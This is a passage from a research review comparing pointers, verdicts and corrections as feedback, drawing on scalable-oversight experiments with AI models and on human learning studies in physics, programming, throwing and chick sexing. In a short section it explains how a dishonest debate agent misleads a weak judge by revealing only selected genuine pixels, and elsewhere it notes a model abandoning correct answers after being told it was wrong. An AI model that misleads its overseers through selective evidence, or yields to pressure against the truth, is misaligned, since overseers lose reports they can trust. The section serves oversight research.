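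The new display combined pointers with verdicts. It put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent considered complete, even when the agent was mistaken. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. A display with the same links and highlights but no check marks would test this.

### Suggesting what to research

An assistant can also tell people which claims to investigate without judging those claims itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on law, surgery and Lojban.

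People first gave their own estimate. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, in order of priority, that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, the first question was about the exact meaning of the word GPT-4 had chosen for "cry". Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, without AI chatbots.

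The suggested questions did not help. People who received them got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for people who did not. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75%. People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

The quality of the suggestions may explain part of this result. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its six suggestions would probably lead a nonexpert in a useful direction, but often fewer than half would. People had also read GPT-4's answer and argument before they began their research, so they may already have formed a view. The experiment did not test the suggestions without that verdict.

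This result is evidence against the idea that pointers can help overseers who don't know enough to grade an answer. The freelancers lacked that knowledge, and telling them where to look was not enough. Jain and colleagues gave people more help by supplying the relevant quotations, and they tested this evidence on sentences where people already outperformed the assistant. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment, with more encouraging results, in which people answered questions with a model's help. They concluded that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

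### Misleading by selection

A pointer can mislead even when everything it points to is genuine, because someone chose what to show. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) studied a simple case in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents saw a whole picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not alter, to a weak judge, a small image classifier that saw only those few pixels.

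Suppose the digit is an 8 and the dishonest agent wants the judge to think it is a 3. A 3 looks much like an 8 with the left side missing, so the agent can choose to reveal only pixels from the right side. The pixels are real, but together they suggest the wrong digit. The honest agent can respond by revealing a pixel on the left, where a 3 would have no ink.

The judge was much more accurate when the agents chose the pixels in a debate than when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Agents could still choose misleading pixels, but an opponent that could see the whole picture could usually counter them.

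This method has a limit in the reverse case, when the digit is a 3 and the dishonest agent argues for an 8. The important fact is then that the left side is empty, but the agents could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest agent could not point to the gap. Human graders face a similar problem when an answer leaves something out. In the studies of agents' work, people wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which sources it had not consulted, neither of which appears in a list of its actions.

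Selection can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones and send people the ones it was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not improve on tests of whether an AI was behaving deceptively. In those tests, the model sent people questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI's behavior was suspicious.

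An opposing pointer may not protect people as well as it protected the image classifier. Jain and colleagues' debate display avoided the over-reliance caused by a single full case, but people who used it were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but people who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong.

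Neither experiment trained its models to argue against each other. Jain and colleagues also showed their raters twice as much text as in the next longest display, and the raters may have ignored much of it.

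## Physics students given visual cues, verdicts, both or neither

Human graders judge someone else's answers, but students solve the problems themselves, so researchers can test whether feedback still helps them on new problems after it stops. A group at Kansas State University did this with physics students. Some saw cues that marked the relevant parts of a diagram, some were told whether their answers were right, some got both, and some got neither. Researchers need all four conditions to separate the effect of the cues from the effect of the verdicts.

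### Guiding attention on a puzzle

The idea behind the cues comes from research on Duncker's radiation problem, a puzzle in psychology. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. A laser strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak lasers at the tumor from different directions, so that they do damage only where they meet.

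In 2003, Grant and Spivey gave people this problem with a diagram. One group saw the relevant part of the diagram pulse, repeatedly growing by six pixels. A second group saw an irrelevant part pulse, and a third saw a still diagram. *Can short duration visual cues influence students' reasoning and eye movements* (Madsen, Rouinfar and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first group looked at the relevant part longer and was significantly more likely to solve the problem than the other two. The second group was a wrong-pointer control, so the benefit depended on which part pulsed.

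Thomas and Lleras followed this up in 2007 with a different cue. People looked at the diagram freely for 26 seconds, then saw moving characters for 4 seconds, in a cycle that repeated up to 20 times. The characters moved in one of four patterns, and people solved the problem more often when the characters moved from outside the skin to the tumor from several sides, though they did not realize that the movement was related to the solution. In 2009, Thomas and Lleras asked some people to follow the characters with their eyes and others to follow them while looking at the center of the screen. These two groups did not differ significantly, and both did better than the remaining groups. The benefit therefore seems to come from shifting attention, whether or not the eyes move.

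These follow-ups support the general idea, but they used different cues from Grant and Spivey's experiment, so they are not exact replications. The moving characters also acted out the solution, which makes them closer to a correction than to a pointer. All three studies measured whether people solved the same puzzle, so they don't show whether the cues helped with any other problem.

### The first physics cues

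The Kansas State group wanted to know whether cues could help with ordinary physics problems, where students can't trace out the answer by moving their attention along a path. They chose problems with diagrams in which one area contains the information needed and another suggests a common wrong answer. They had found earlier that students who answered correctly looked longer at the relevant area, while those who answered incorrectly looked longer at the misleading one. This didn't show that looking at the relevant area leads to correct answers, because students who know the physics also know where to look.

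In the doctoral dissertation *Studies of Visual Attention in Physics Problem Solving*, Madsen reports that changing the contrast of a diagram's lines to make part of it stand out affected neither where students looked nor what they answered. The students' existing knowledge seemed to guide their eyes more strongly than the diagram's appearance did.

Madsen and colleagues then tried moving cues with 63 students, using four sets of problems about a roller coaster, rolling balls, a skier and a graph of motion. Students who got the first problem in a set wrong saw up to four similar training problems, then a transfer problem that tested the same concept with a different diagram. For half of the students, colored shapes moved around each training diagram for six seconds, in a pattern based on the eye movements of people who had solved the problem. The transfer problem had no cues. The researchers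 told the students to follow the shapes with their eyes, but not what the shapes were for.

For students who got the first problem wrong, the table shows how many solved at least one training problem and how many solved the transfer problem.

| Problem set | Training, cued | Training, uncued | Transfer, cued | Transfer, uncued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller coaster | 6 of 20 | 0 of 19 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 19 |
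| Ball | 7 of 17 | 6 of 19 | 8 of 17 | 3 of 19 |
| Skier | 4 of 10 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 14 |
| Graph | 6 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 7 of 22 | 6 of 28 |

Madsen and colleagues report a significant effect on training only for the roller coaster set and a significant effect on transfer only for the ball set. They could not explain why the two effects appeared in different sets.

The evidence for transfer is weaker than the reported *p*-values make it look. They match the probability of exactly the observed counts, but the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which should also include the probability of every result at least as unlikely. Recalculating from the counts gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.020 for roller coaster training, which is still significant, and 0.070 for ball transfer, which is not.

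However, the cued students did better in every comparison. Across all four sets, 33% of cued attempts succeeded in training, compared with 14% of uncued ones. On transfer, the rates were 29% and 15%. These totals count many students more than once, but they suggest that the cues had some effect and that each set had too few students to detect it reliably.

The cues had a clearer effect on where students looked than on their answers. In three of the four sets, cued students spent a significantly smaller share of their time on the transfer problems looking at the misleading area. On the skier problem, the share was 18% for cued students and 49% for uncued students, but only two students in each group solved it. Similarly, vision models trained on human marks sometimes attended to better places without giving better answers.

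Some students also didn't understand the cues. One said afterwards that they had just followed the shapes as instructed. Another realized only during the interview that the dots were meant for comparing the heights of two carts.

### Adding verdicts and better cues

In *Can Visual Cues and Correctness Feedback Influence Students' Reasoning?* (2013), Rouinfar, Agra and colleagues tried again with 90 students from an introductory mechanics course. They redesigned the cues, told students they were hints, and let students replay them. They also added verdicts, because students in the earlier study who got the first problem wrong tended to use the same wrong method on every problem, apparently without noticing that it didn't work.

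Each student worked through four sets of problems in an interview of 50 to 60 minutes. A set had a first problem, six similar training problems and a transfer problem. The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups:

- 22 students saw cues and heard verdicts.
- 22 saw cues only.
- 24 heard verdicts only.
- 22 got neither.

In one set of problems, students compare the final speeds of two carts that roll down different tracks. The carts have the same mass, start at rest and experience no friction. A cart that drops a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so only the starting and finishing heights matter. Students often mistakenly compare the shapes of the tracks.

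On each training problem, the cue highlighted the carts' starting and finishing positions, one after another, over eight seconds. It did not explain that the heights mattered or reveal which cart was faster. The transfer problem, described in the study's poster, asks about two identical balls rolling down a hill and has no cue. It tests near transfer and comes only minutes after the training. Still, Zu, Agra and colleagues note in *Effects of Visual Cues and Video Solutions on Conceptual Tasks* that students often struggle to apply what they have learned, even after solving similar problems.

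Some of the other cues gave more help than a simple pointer would. In the skier set, the cue highlighted the height of each slope and grayed out its shape, so it showed students what to ignore as well as where to look. In the graph set, students had to find when two objects were moving at the same speed, and the cue drew tangent lines at several points to show the steepness they needed to compare. The results therefore apply to visual hints carefully designed by people who knew the solutions, and may not apply to cues that only show where to look.

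The verdict was "correct" or "incorrect". To be judged correct, a student had to give both the right answer and a scientifically correct explanation.

Cued students saw a cue on every training problem, however well they had done on the previous one. Seeing a cue therefore did not reveal a verdict, whereas seeing a pointer did in many of the AI experiments. A cue might still have made students doubt their approach by drawing attention to something they had ignored.

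### Results in training and on new problems

Students who solved the first problem in a set did equally well in training regardless of the help they got. Among students who got it wrong, those given both cues and verdicts solved the largest share of the training problems, followed by those given cues only, verdicts only and neither, in that order. Each of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers combined the four sets.

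Students given both visual cues and verdicts improved sharply on the first training problem. Those given only one improved more gradually, and those given neither did not improve during training.

The order was less clear within individual sets. In the table, "level" means no significant difference. Cramér's V measures how strongly a student's group was associated with solving the transfer problem, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

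| Problem set | Order in training | Transfer, Cramér's V | Transfer, *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Both and cues only level, then verdicts only, then neither | 0.571 | below 0.001 |
| Cart | Both ahead of the other three | 0.300 | 0.048 |
| Graph | Both, then cues only and verdicts only level, then neither | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| Skier | Both ahead of the other three, and cues only ahead of neither | 0.413 | 0.002 |

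Students given only cues did significantly better than those given only verdicts in just one set, the ball set. The other three sets gave no clear evidence that cues were better than verdicts, even during training.

On the transfer problems, students who had received both cues and verdicts did significantly better than the other groups in all four sets. Students who had received neither did significantly worse in every set except the cart set. Rouinfar and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between cues alone and verdicts alone on these problems, so the study does not establish that cues transfer better than verdicts.

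Rouinfar, Agra and colleagues (2014), in *Linking attentional processes and conceptual problem solving*, later analysed the eye movements of 80 students in the same experiment, grouping them by whether they had seen cues. Cued students solved 69.7% of the transfer problems, compared with 35.3% for uncued students. The cued students may have been slightly better to begin with, since they solved 33.6% of the first problems and uncued students solved 23.4%, although this difference was not significant. The reported figures imply that when students got the first problem in a set wrong, cued students solved the transfer problem about 65% of the time and uncued students about 23%.

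This is strong evidence that adding cues to practice improves transfer. But some students in both groups also heard verdicts, so the comparison is between practice with and without cues, not between cues and verdicts. Rouinfar and colleagues say that cues alone worked better than verdicts alone, but they don't give separate transfer scores for those two conditions.

They also report that cues and verdicts each improved accuracy, with no significant interaction between the two, so there was no evidence that the benefit of cues depended on whether students also received verdicts. If cues had helped mainly by revealing that an answer was wrong, they should have helped much less for students who were also told the verdict. The groups were too small to rule out a modest overlap, but cues and verdicts seem to have helped students in different ways.

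Rouinfar and colleagues explain this using a theory of how people solve problems that require insight. In this theory, people get stuck when they represent a problem in a way that doesn't lead to the solution, and they must represent it differently to make progress. Students who are told their answer is incorrect learn that their method has failed, which they might not otherwise notice. A cue then draws their attention to information they can use to form a better one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure when students felt stuck, and cues alone may sometimes have made them reconsider.

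### How far to trust the comparison

Each group had only 22 to 24 students, so the study could detect large differences but easily miss smaller ones. The lack of a significant difference between cues and verdicts in three of the training sets is therefore weak evidence that the two worked equally well.

The combined training analysis also treated 356 results from 90 students as if they were independent. Each student contributed up to four results, and a student who does well on one set will probably do well on others. With four results per student and a correlation of *r* between them, the number of independent results that would carry the same information is about

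356 / (1 + 3*r*).

If *r* were 0.3, for example, the 356 results would provide only as much information as about 187 independent ones. The overall effect among students who failed the first problem was large enough to remain statistically significant after such an adjustment, but the smaller difference between cues alone and verdicts alone might not remain so.

The transfer results don't have this problem, because the researchers tested each set separately and each student gave only one answer per set. But running four tests raises the chance of a false positive. A standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125. The results for the ball, graph and skier sets meet that threshold, but the result for the cart set does not.

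Scoring may have introduced some bias. The interviewer judged the spoken answers against a fixed rubric and asked for clarification when an answer was vague. But whoever gave a student verdicts knew the student was in a verdict group, which could have influenced the judgments or the follow-up questions.

The design's largest gap is that it had no control condition in which the cues highlighted the wrong feature, such as the shape of the tracks in the cart problem. The cues may therefore have helped partly by making students pause or look at the diagram again. Grant and Spivey's control makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but it involved a different puzzle.

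The eye-tracking data is some indirect evidence that the location mattered. Among cued students who had just answered a problem incorrectly, those who got the next one right had watched the cue more closely than those who got it wrong. However, more motivated students may both watch cues more closely and solve more problems.

The redesign changed several things at once, so it is unclear why these cues worked so much better than the first ones. Rouinfar and colleagues suggest testing whether it matters that students know the cues are hints. An accurate cue may do little if learners don't recognize it as a hint.

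### What the eye movements show

Improvement on a transfer problem could mean that students have learned to look longer at the relevant part of a diagram, or that they have learned to get information from it more quickly. The 2014 study tested these two possibilities. To compare areas of different sizes, the researchers calculated

viewing ratio = (percentage of viewing time spent on an area) / (percentage of the screen the area covers).

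For example, an area that covers 5% of the screen and gets 40% of the viewing time has a ratio of 8.

The researchers focused on cases in which a student got the first problem in a set wrong and the transfer problem right. There were 66 such cases among cued students and 30 among uncued students. Between the two problems, the viewing ratio for the relevant area nearly doubled for cued students and more than tripled for uncued students, so by the transfer problem the cued students were spending a smaller share of their time on the relevant area than the uncued students.

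In the relevant area, the cued students' eyes also rested on one spot for less time before moving, an average of 239 milliseconds compared with 280 for uncued students. Longer pauses usually mean that someone finds the information harder to process. Across the whole diagram, the averages were similar, at 227 and 219 milliseconds, so the cued students were not simply faster at looking at everything.

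Rouinfar and colleagues conclude that repeated cues had made extracting the relevant information more automatic. This is encouraging for feedback whose effects are meant to last, because it suggests that students had learned to direct their own attention without the cues.

Practice could explain some of the difference more simply. Among the students who improved, 73% of the cued group solved the first training problem, compared with 20% of the uncued group. By the sixth, the figures were 92% and 73%. The cued students had therefore used the right information successfully more often before they reached the transfer problem. Rouinfar and colleagues think cues make the process automatic through this practice, but any other help that produced early success might have had the same effect. The comparison also includes only students who improved. Since 34 of the 38 cued students improved on at least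 one set but only 21 of the 42 uncued students did, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Verdicts helped students solve problems but had no significant effect on any of the eye-movement measures, alone or in combination with cues. They may have worked mainly by prompting students to think differently about what they saw. After disappointing results with the first cues, Rouinfar and colleagues concluded that students need to attend to the relevant information to solve these problems, but that doing so is generally not enough.

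### Harder transfer and a test two weeks later

The 2013 experiment tested transfer only within the same session. *Influence of visual cueing and outcome feedback on students' visual attention* (Agra, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) added a delayed test, with 89 students in introductory mechanics courses. Each of the four problem sets now had a first problem, four training problems, a near-transfer problem and a far-transfer problem. Two weeks later, the students solved the near- and far-transfer problems again.

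The combination of cues and verdicts significantly improved performance on the transfer problems, both in the original session and two weeks later. This is better evidence of lasting learning than the earlier experiments provide, and it repeats their main result with a new group of students. But since the result is again for the combination, it does not show that the benefit of cues lasts longer than that of verdicts. The students had also seen the delayed problems before, so they may have partly remembered their earlier work. A test with new problems would show more clearly whether they could still apply the physics.

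Agra and colleagues also found that cues and verdicts had different effects on how students shifted their attention to the relevant areas, both on the transfer problems and after the delay. This is further evidence that the two kinds of feedback work differently, even when both lead to better answers.

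## Marked errors, corrections and verdicts in other human skills

The physics students saw cues or heard verdicts, but nobody corrected their work, so those experiments can't show whether pointing to an error works better than correcting it. Studies of programming and throwing come closer to comparing the two, and pointing did not beat correcting in either. Student programmers scored the same on tests whether a tutor flagged their errors or explained each one and made them fix it. People learning to throw improved their form more when told how to correct it than when told where to look.

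### What the large reviews compare

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 measured effects and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explained the harmful cases.

Reviews like this express each result as a standardized difference,

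*d* = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

If students with feedback average 75 on a test, students without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.5. Kluger and DeNisi's average was 0.41. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found a similar average of 0.48 from 435 studies in education, after removing extreme results. About 17% of the effects were negative.

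They also compared three types of feedback. For each *d*, the last column shows the share of students without feedback who would score below the average student with feedback, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | *d* | 95% confidence interval | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 59% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 68% |
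| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 84% |

Feedback with more information had larger effects, but the categories don't separate pointers from corrections. Corrective feedback typically told students whether they were right and gave them the right answer, so it combined a verdict with a correction. High-information feedback also gave students help with monitoring their attention, emotions or motivation.

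The results for the three types also come from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests. The average *d* was 0.63 in studies that compared the same students before and after feedback, and 0.42 in studies with a control group. This difference between study designs is about as large as the difference between corrective feedback and rewards or punishments, so experiments that give different kinds of feedback to learners of the same skill are much better evidence for comparing the types.

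### Flagged errors in a programming tutor

Corbett and Anderson (2001), in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring*, compared four versions of a program that teaches coding. Students finished the exercises fastest when the tutor responded to each error immediately and made them fix it before going on. But they did no better on tests than students whose tutor only flagged errors or waited for them to ask for help.

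In an earlier experiment with the same four conditions, published in 1991, students worked through five lessons in LISP, a programming language. They then took one test on paper and another in an ordinary LISP system, with no help from the tutor on either.

| Version | What the student received | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | An explanation of each error, which the student had to fix before continuing | 55% |
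| Flagged errors | Each error in bold type, with an explanation on request | 55% |
| Feedback on request | Nothing until the student asked, then the first error and an explanation | 58% |
| Verdict only | On request, whether the program was correct | 43% |

Students did better with each of the three versions that gave more than a verdict than with the verdict alone, and results for those three did not differ significantly. This suggests that students learn as much from flagged errors as from immediate correction. However, students with flagged errors could also read the explanations, so this version did more than show where the errors were. The immediate version also did not give a full correction, since students still had to fix the code themselves.

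Students who received only verdicts may have scored lower simply because they solved fewer exercises during practice. They took about three times as long as students with immediate correction and still left 25% of the exercises unsolved, while the other students had to reach a working solution to every exercise. If test scores rise in proportion to the number of exercises solved, a group that solved three quarters of them would score about 0.75 × 55%, or 41%, close to the actual 43%. This rough calculation fits the researchers' conclusion that test performance depended mainly on which exercises students had solved and understood. On this view, flags and explanations help students learn to program by helping them finish the exercises.

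Students made little use of the control the less directive versions gave them. They fixed flagged errors immediately 80% of the time. When the tutor gave feedback only on request, students completed a first draft before asking for it in 90% of exercises. These habits may have made the versions more alike in practice than in design.

### Cues and corrections for throwing

A closer comparison of pointers and corrections comes from Michael Kernodle's research on the overarm throw. Kernodle (1988), in *The Relative Effects of Four Types of Information Presentation*, gave learners one of four kinds of feedback:

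- **Results:** how well the throw had gone, which is a verdict.
- **Replay:** a video of the throw, with nothing to indicate which part mattered.
- **Replay with cues:** directions to the relevant parts of the movement, which are pointers.
- **Replay with instructions:** what to change on the next throw, which is a correction.

For example, a cue might tell someone to watch their hips, and an instruction might tell them to turn their hips sooner.

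A panel of judges rated the learners' throwing form. All four groups improved, but learners given instructions (corrections) did significantly better than all the others. Those given cues (pointers) did significantly better than the remaining two groups, which included learners given verdicts and did not differ significantly from each other.

The results for distance are less clear. Kernodle found no significant differences between the groups, although learners given cues or instructions increasingly threw farther than the others. A later journal article on the same four conditions, covering 12 practice sessions, did report that learners given instructions threw significantly farther than those given only results or only a replay.

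The replay had a weak effect, even though it contained everything the cues pointed to. Learners who watched their own throws without guidance apparently couldn't tell which parts of the movement mattered. Their form improved when cues directed their attention to those parts. This is good evidence that directing attention can make existing information more useful, though a comparison with a cue to an irrelevant part of the movement would have been a stronger test.

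The ratings cover throws made during the weeks of practice, when learners were still receiving feedback. They show which feedback produced faster improvement, but they are weaker evidence about which improvement would have lasted once the feedback stopped.

### One minute of instruction on chick sexing

Hatcheries that supply egg producers need to separate male from female chicks soon after hatching, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Professional sexers do this by looking at the bead, a genital bump about the size of a pinhead. They can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

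Chick sexers learn the skill largely from verdicts. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had learned by sorting live birds that experts then checked. None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best, about 99.4%. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each bird they classified correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake.

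Biederman and Shiffrar tested whether such a diagram would help. They had 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task judge the sex of chicks from 18 pictures of genitals, half of them male. About half the participants then spent a minute reading an instruction sheet. It explained how to find the bead using two large lobes near the bottom of each picture, and said that male beads look round, like a ball, while female ones look pointed or flat. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order, without being told which of their first answers had been right.

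Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% with the instructions and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% without them. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. This rise is better evidence than the raw scores that the novices learned something close to what experts use from the sheet.

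The comparison with the professionals does not show that one minute of instruction can replace years of practice. The pictures came from 1940 and 1941 articles illustrating rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each type by how common it is, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%. The professionals normally work with live birds and can press on the bead to see its shape more clearly. Some of the pictures hid that shape. In one, a female's bead pointed toward the camera and looked round, and all five professionals called the bird male.

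The experiment is also weak evidence for pointers, because people learned from the sheet both where to look and what to look for. Most of the novices had already treated a prominent bead as a sign of a male, and they went wrong when a male's bead was small or a female's was large. So many of them were probably looking in the right place before they read the sheet, but judging by size instead of shape. The professionals also knew to look at the bead and still needed years to master the rare types. Giving some people only the first half of the sheet, on how to find the bead, would have shown how much knowing the location helps.

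The researchers wrote the sheet with the help of something closer to a pure pointer. Biederman had studied pictures of chicks on and off for almost 20 years without working out how males differed from females. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. When they examined the circled areas, they found the difference in shape, and Carlson agreed with it when they showed him a sketch. This is an anecdote, and the researchers also had some sexers' descriptions of the beads as "round" or "pointy". But it illustrates how a pointer can lead to a general rule when the learner can compare the marked places and work out what they have in common.

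The second test came immediately after the instructions and used the same pictures. Nobody had told people the answers, so they could not have memorized them and must have learned to apply the rule. The test did not measure whether they would remember the rule a month later or could use it on a live chick.

### Faster practice and lasting skill

Feedback that speeds up practice may have no effect on later test performance. The LISP tutor's developers found this when they compared a version that explained errors with one that only flagged them and pointed out correct solutions.

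| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per programming rule applied | 15% | 22% |
| Errors fixed on the first try | 65% | 38% |
| Score on a quiz after the exercises | 90% | 91% |
| Score on the final exam | 76% | 80% |

The explanations made students much better at fixing the error in front of them, but neither test showed a significant difference. An experiment that measured only the repaired programs would have shown a large benefit without revealing that it didn't last. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where ordinary training with critiques improved revised answers much more than first attempts.

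Better explanations can sometimes have a lasting effect. McKendree first found the same result with a tutor for geometry proofs, whose messages sped up practice but brought no permanent benefit. She then rewrote the messages to fit the specific problems more closely, and in a second evaluation they improved students' progress and final achievement. The earlier results therefore show only that the explanations in those tutors added little beyond flagging the errors, not that explanations are useless for long-term learning.

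The feedback that helps people improve fastest during practice may not be the best for retaining a skill. In experiments on simple movements, people improved more slowly when researchers told them their results less often, but they retained the skill better. Giving results only after a whole set of attempts had the same effect. One explanation is that people pay more attention to how their movements felt or looked when they have to wait for feedback. But these experiments varied how often people received a verdict, so they don't show that a pointer would lead to better retention than a correction.

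In second-language writing, a teacher can either underline a mistake and leave the student to fix it or supply the correct form. *The effect of direct and indirect corrective feedback* (Beuningen, de Jong and Kuiken, 2008) describes a dispute over whether correction is worth doing. Truscott, the leading critic, argues that it is ineffective and even harmful because it takes time and energy away from more productive parts of teaching. Earlier research had shown only short-term benefits, and studies of long-term effects had methodological flaws. Because correction takes time, a fair test should compare feedback with an equal amount of extra practice, as well as with no feedback.

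Even a skill that lasts may not carry over to a different setting. In the 1987–88 school year, classes that used an algebra tutor did no better than classes without it. The tutor's developers thought the main reason was its layout. Students entered their work into boxes on the screen but solved equations line by line on paper in the test, and the connection was not obvious to them. Students using a later tutor for word problems, whose screen was easier to relate to the test, did much better in laboratory tests. When learners do no better on a test without feedback, the cause may therefore be a mismatch between the practice and the test rather than a weakness in the feedback.

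### When a learner can't act on a pointer

A pointer should help little if the learner doesn't know enough to act on it. Kumar, of Ramapo College of New Jersey, studied this kind of problem using two tutors that teach loops, program code that repeats an action. Over six semesters, he varied how many times students could revise each answer after the tutor flagged their errors.

In Kumar's experiment, students who didn't yet know the concepts solved fewer problems when they were allowed more revisions, and they learned significantly less as a result. Extra revisions did no harm once students were more familiar with the concepts. The experiment shows that novices can waste time repeatedly trying to fix an error they can see but don't understand. It doesn't show that flags are harmful, because it varied the number of revisions and not whether the tutor flagged errors.

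A bare verdict can have a similar effect. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a review of computer-based feedback led by Van der Kleij, which found that only marking answers wrong and letting students try again was the least effective kind. In some cases, students learned less than they would have with no feedback. They tended to click through the answers until the computer accepted one, so they eventually got the question right without learning how to answer the next one.

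More knowledgeable learners don't always learn best from less help. In experiments with an online mathematics tutor, students with low proficiency learned more when they worked through a problem step by step with the tutor, while highly proficient students learned more from seeing the whole solution at once. A good student may quickly find the part they had missed in a full solution, so giving them only a pointer could waste time.

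Kernodle's results with throwers fit the same explanation. Cues improved the learners' form more than an unguided replay did, so knowing where to look must have been enough to help many of them. Instructions improved it further, which suggests that the learners could not always work out the right movement from the cue. As with the language models in the coding tests, a pointer helps most when the learner only needs to know where the error is.

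Before choosing pointers, a teacher could therefore give a learner several accurately marked errors and count how many the learner can fix. If the learner fixes most of them, pointers are probably enough. If the learner fixes few, the teacher should explain the concept or show a correction, then go back to pointers on later problems.

### Differences between human learners and AI models

These studies involve human limits that AI models may not share. A person can see fine detail in only a small area at a time, so a cue to the right part of a diagram can save search time. A language model processes all the text in its context when it writes each word. It can still miss a faulty step, but not because it was looking elsewhere, as a person might. A gain from redirecting people's eyes is therefore weak evidence that a pointer will help a model.

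People also get tired, and their time is scarce. The LISP students who received only verdicts took three times as long as those who were corrected immediately, which would be a serious problem in a classroom. A model doesn't tire, and developers can have it make thousands of attempts if they can pay for the computing and grade the attempts automatically. The chick sexers each sorted about a million birds a year and eventually made very few mistakes, which shows what large numbers of verdicts can achieve. Learning from verdicts may therefore be too slow for most people but practical for a model. The human comparison is more relevant when each verdict takes an expert's time.

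Some of the disadvantage of verdicts for people may come from discouragement rather than a lack of information. In Wisniewski and colleagues' review, 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and rewards or punishments accounted for most of these. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that controlling or uninformative feedback can weaken students' sense of autonomy and competence. Models also sometimes do worse after a verdict, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned right answers after being told it was wrong, but this doesn't show that the cause is the same.

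Practice also changes a person's memory automatically, and the person then forgets some of what they learned, whereas a conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. The finding that people retain movements better with less frequent feedback therefore has no direct counterpart when a model revises an answer. But it suggests a training experiment in which developers withhold feedback on some attempts and test whether the model later does better without feedback.

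The importance of prior knowledge is easier to apply to models because it depends on the content of the feedback, not on eyesight, fatigue or mood. "Check your hips" gives a thrower no instructions for moving them, just as "check step 4" gives a model no method for counting overlapping groups. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results fit this, since stating the fix helped the small model Qwen3-8B much more than naming the problem did.
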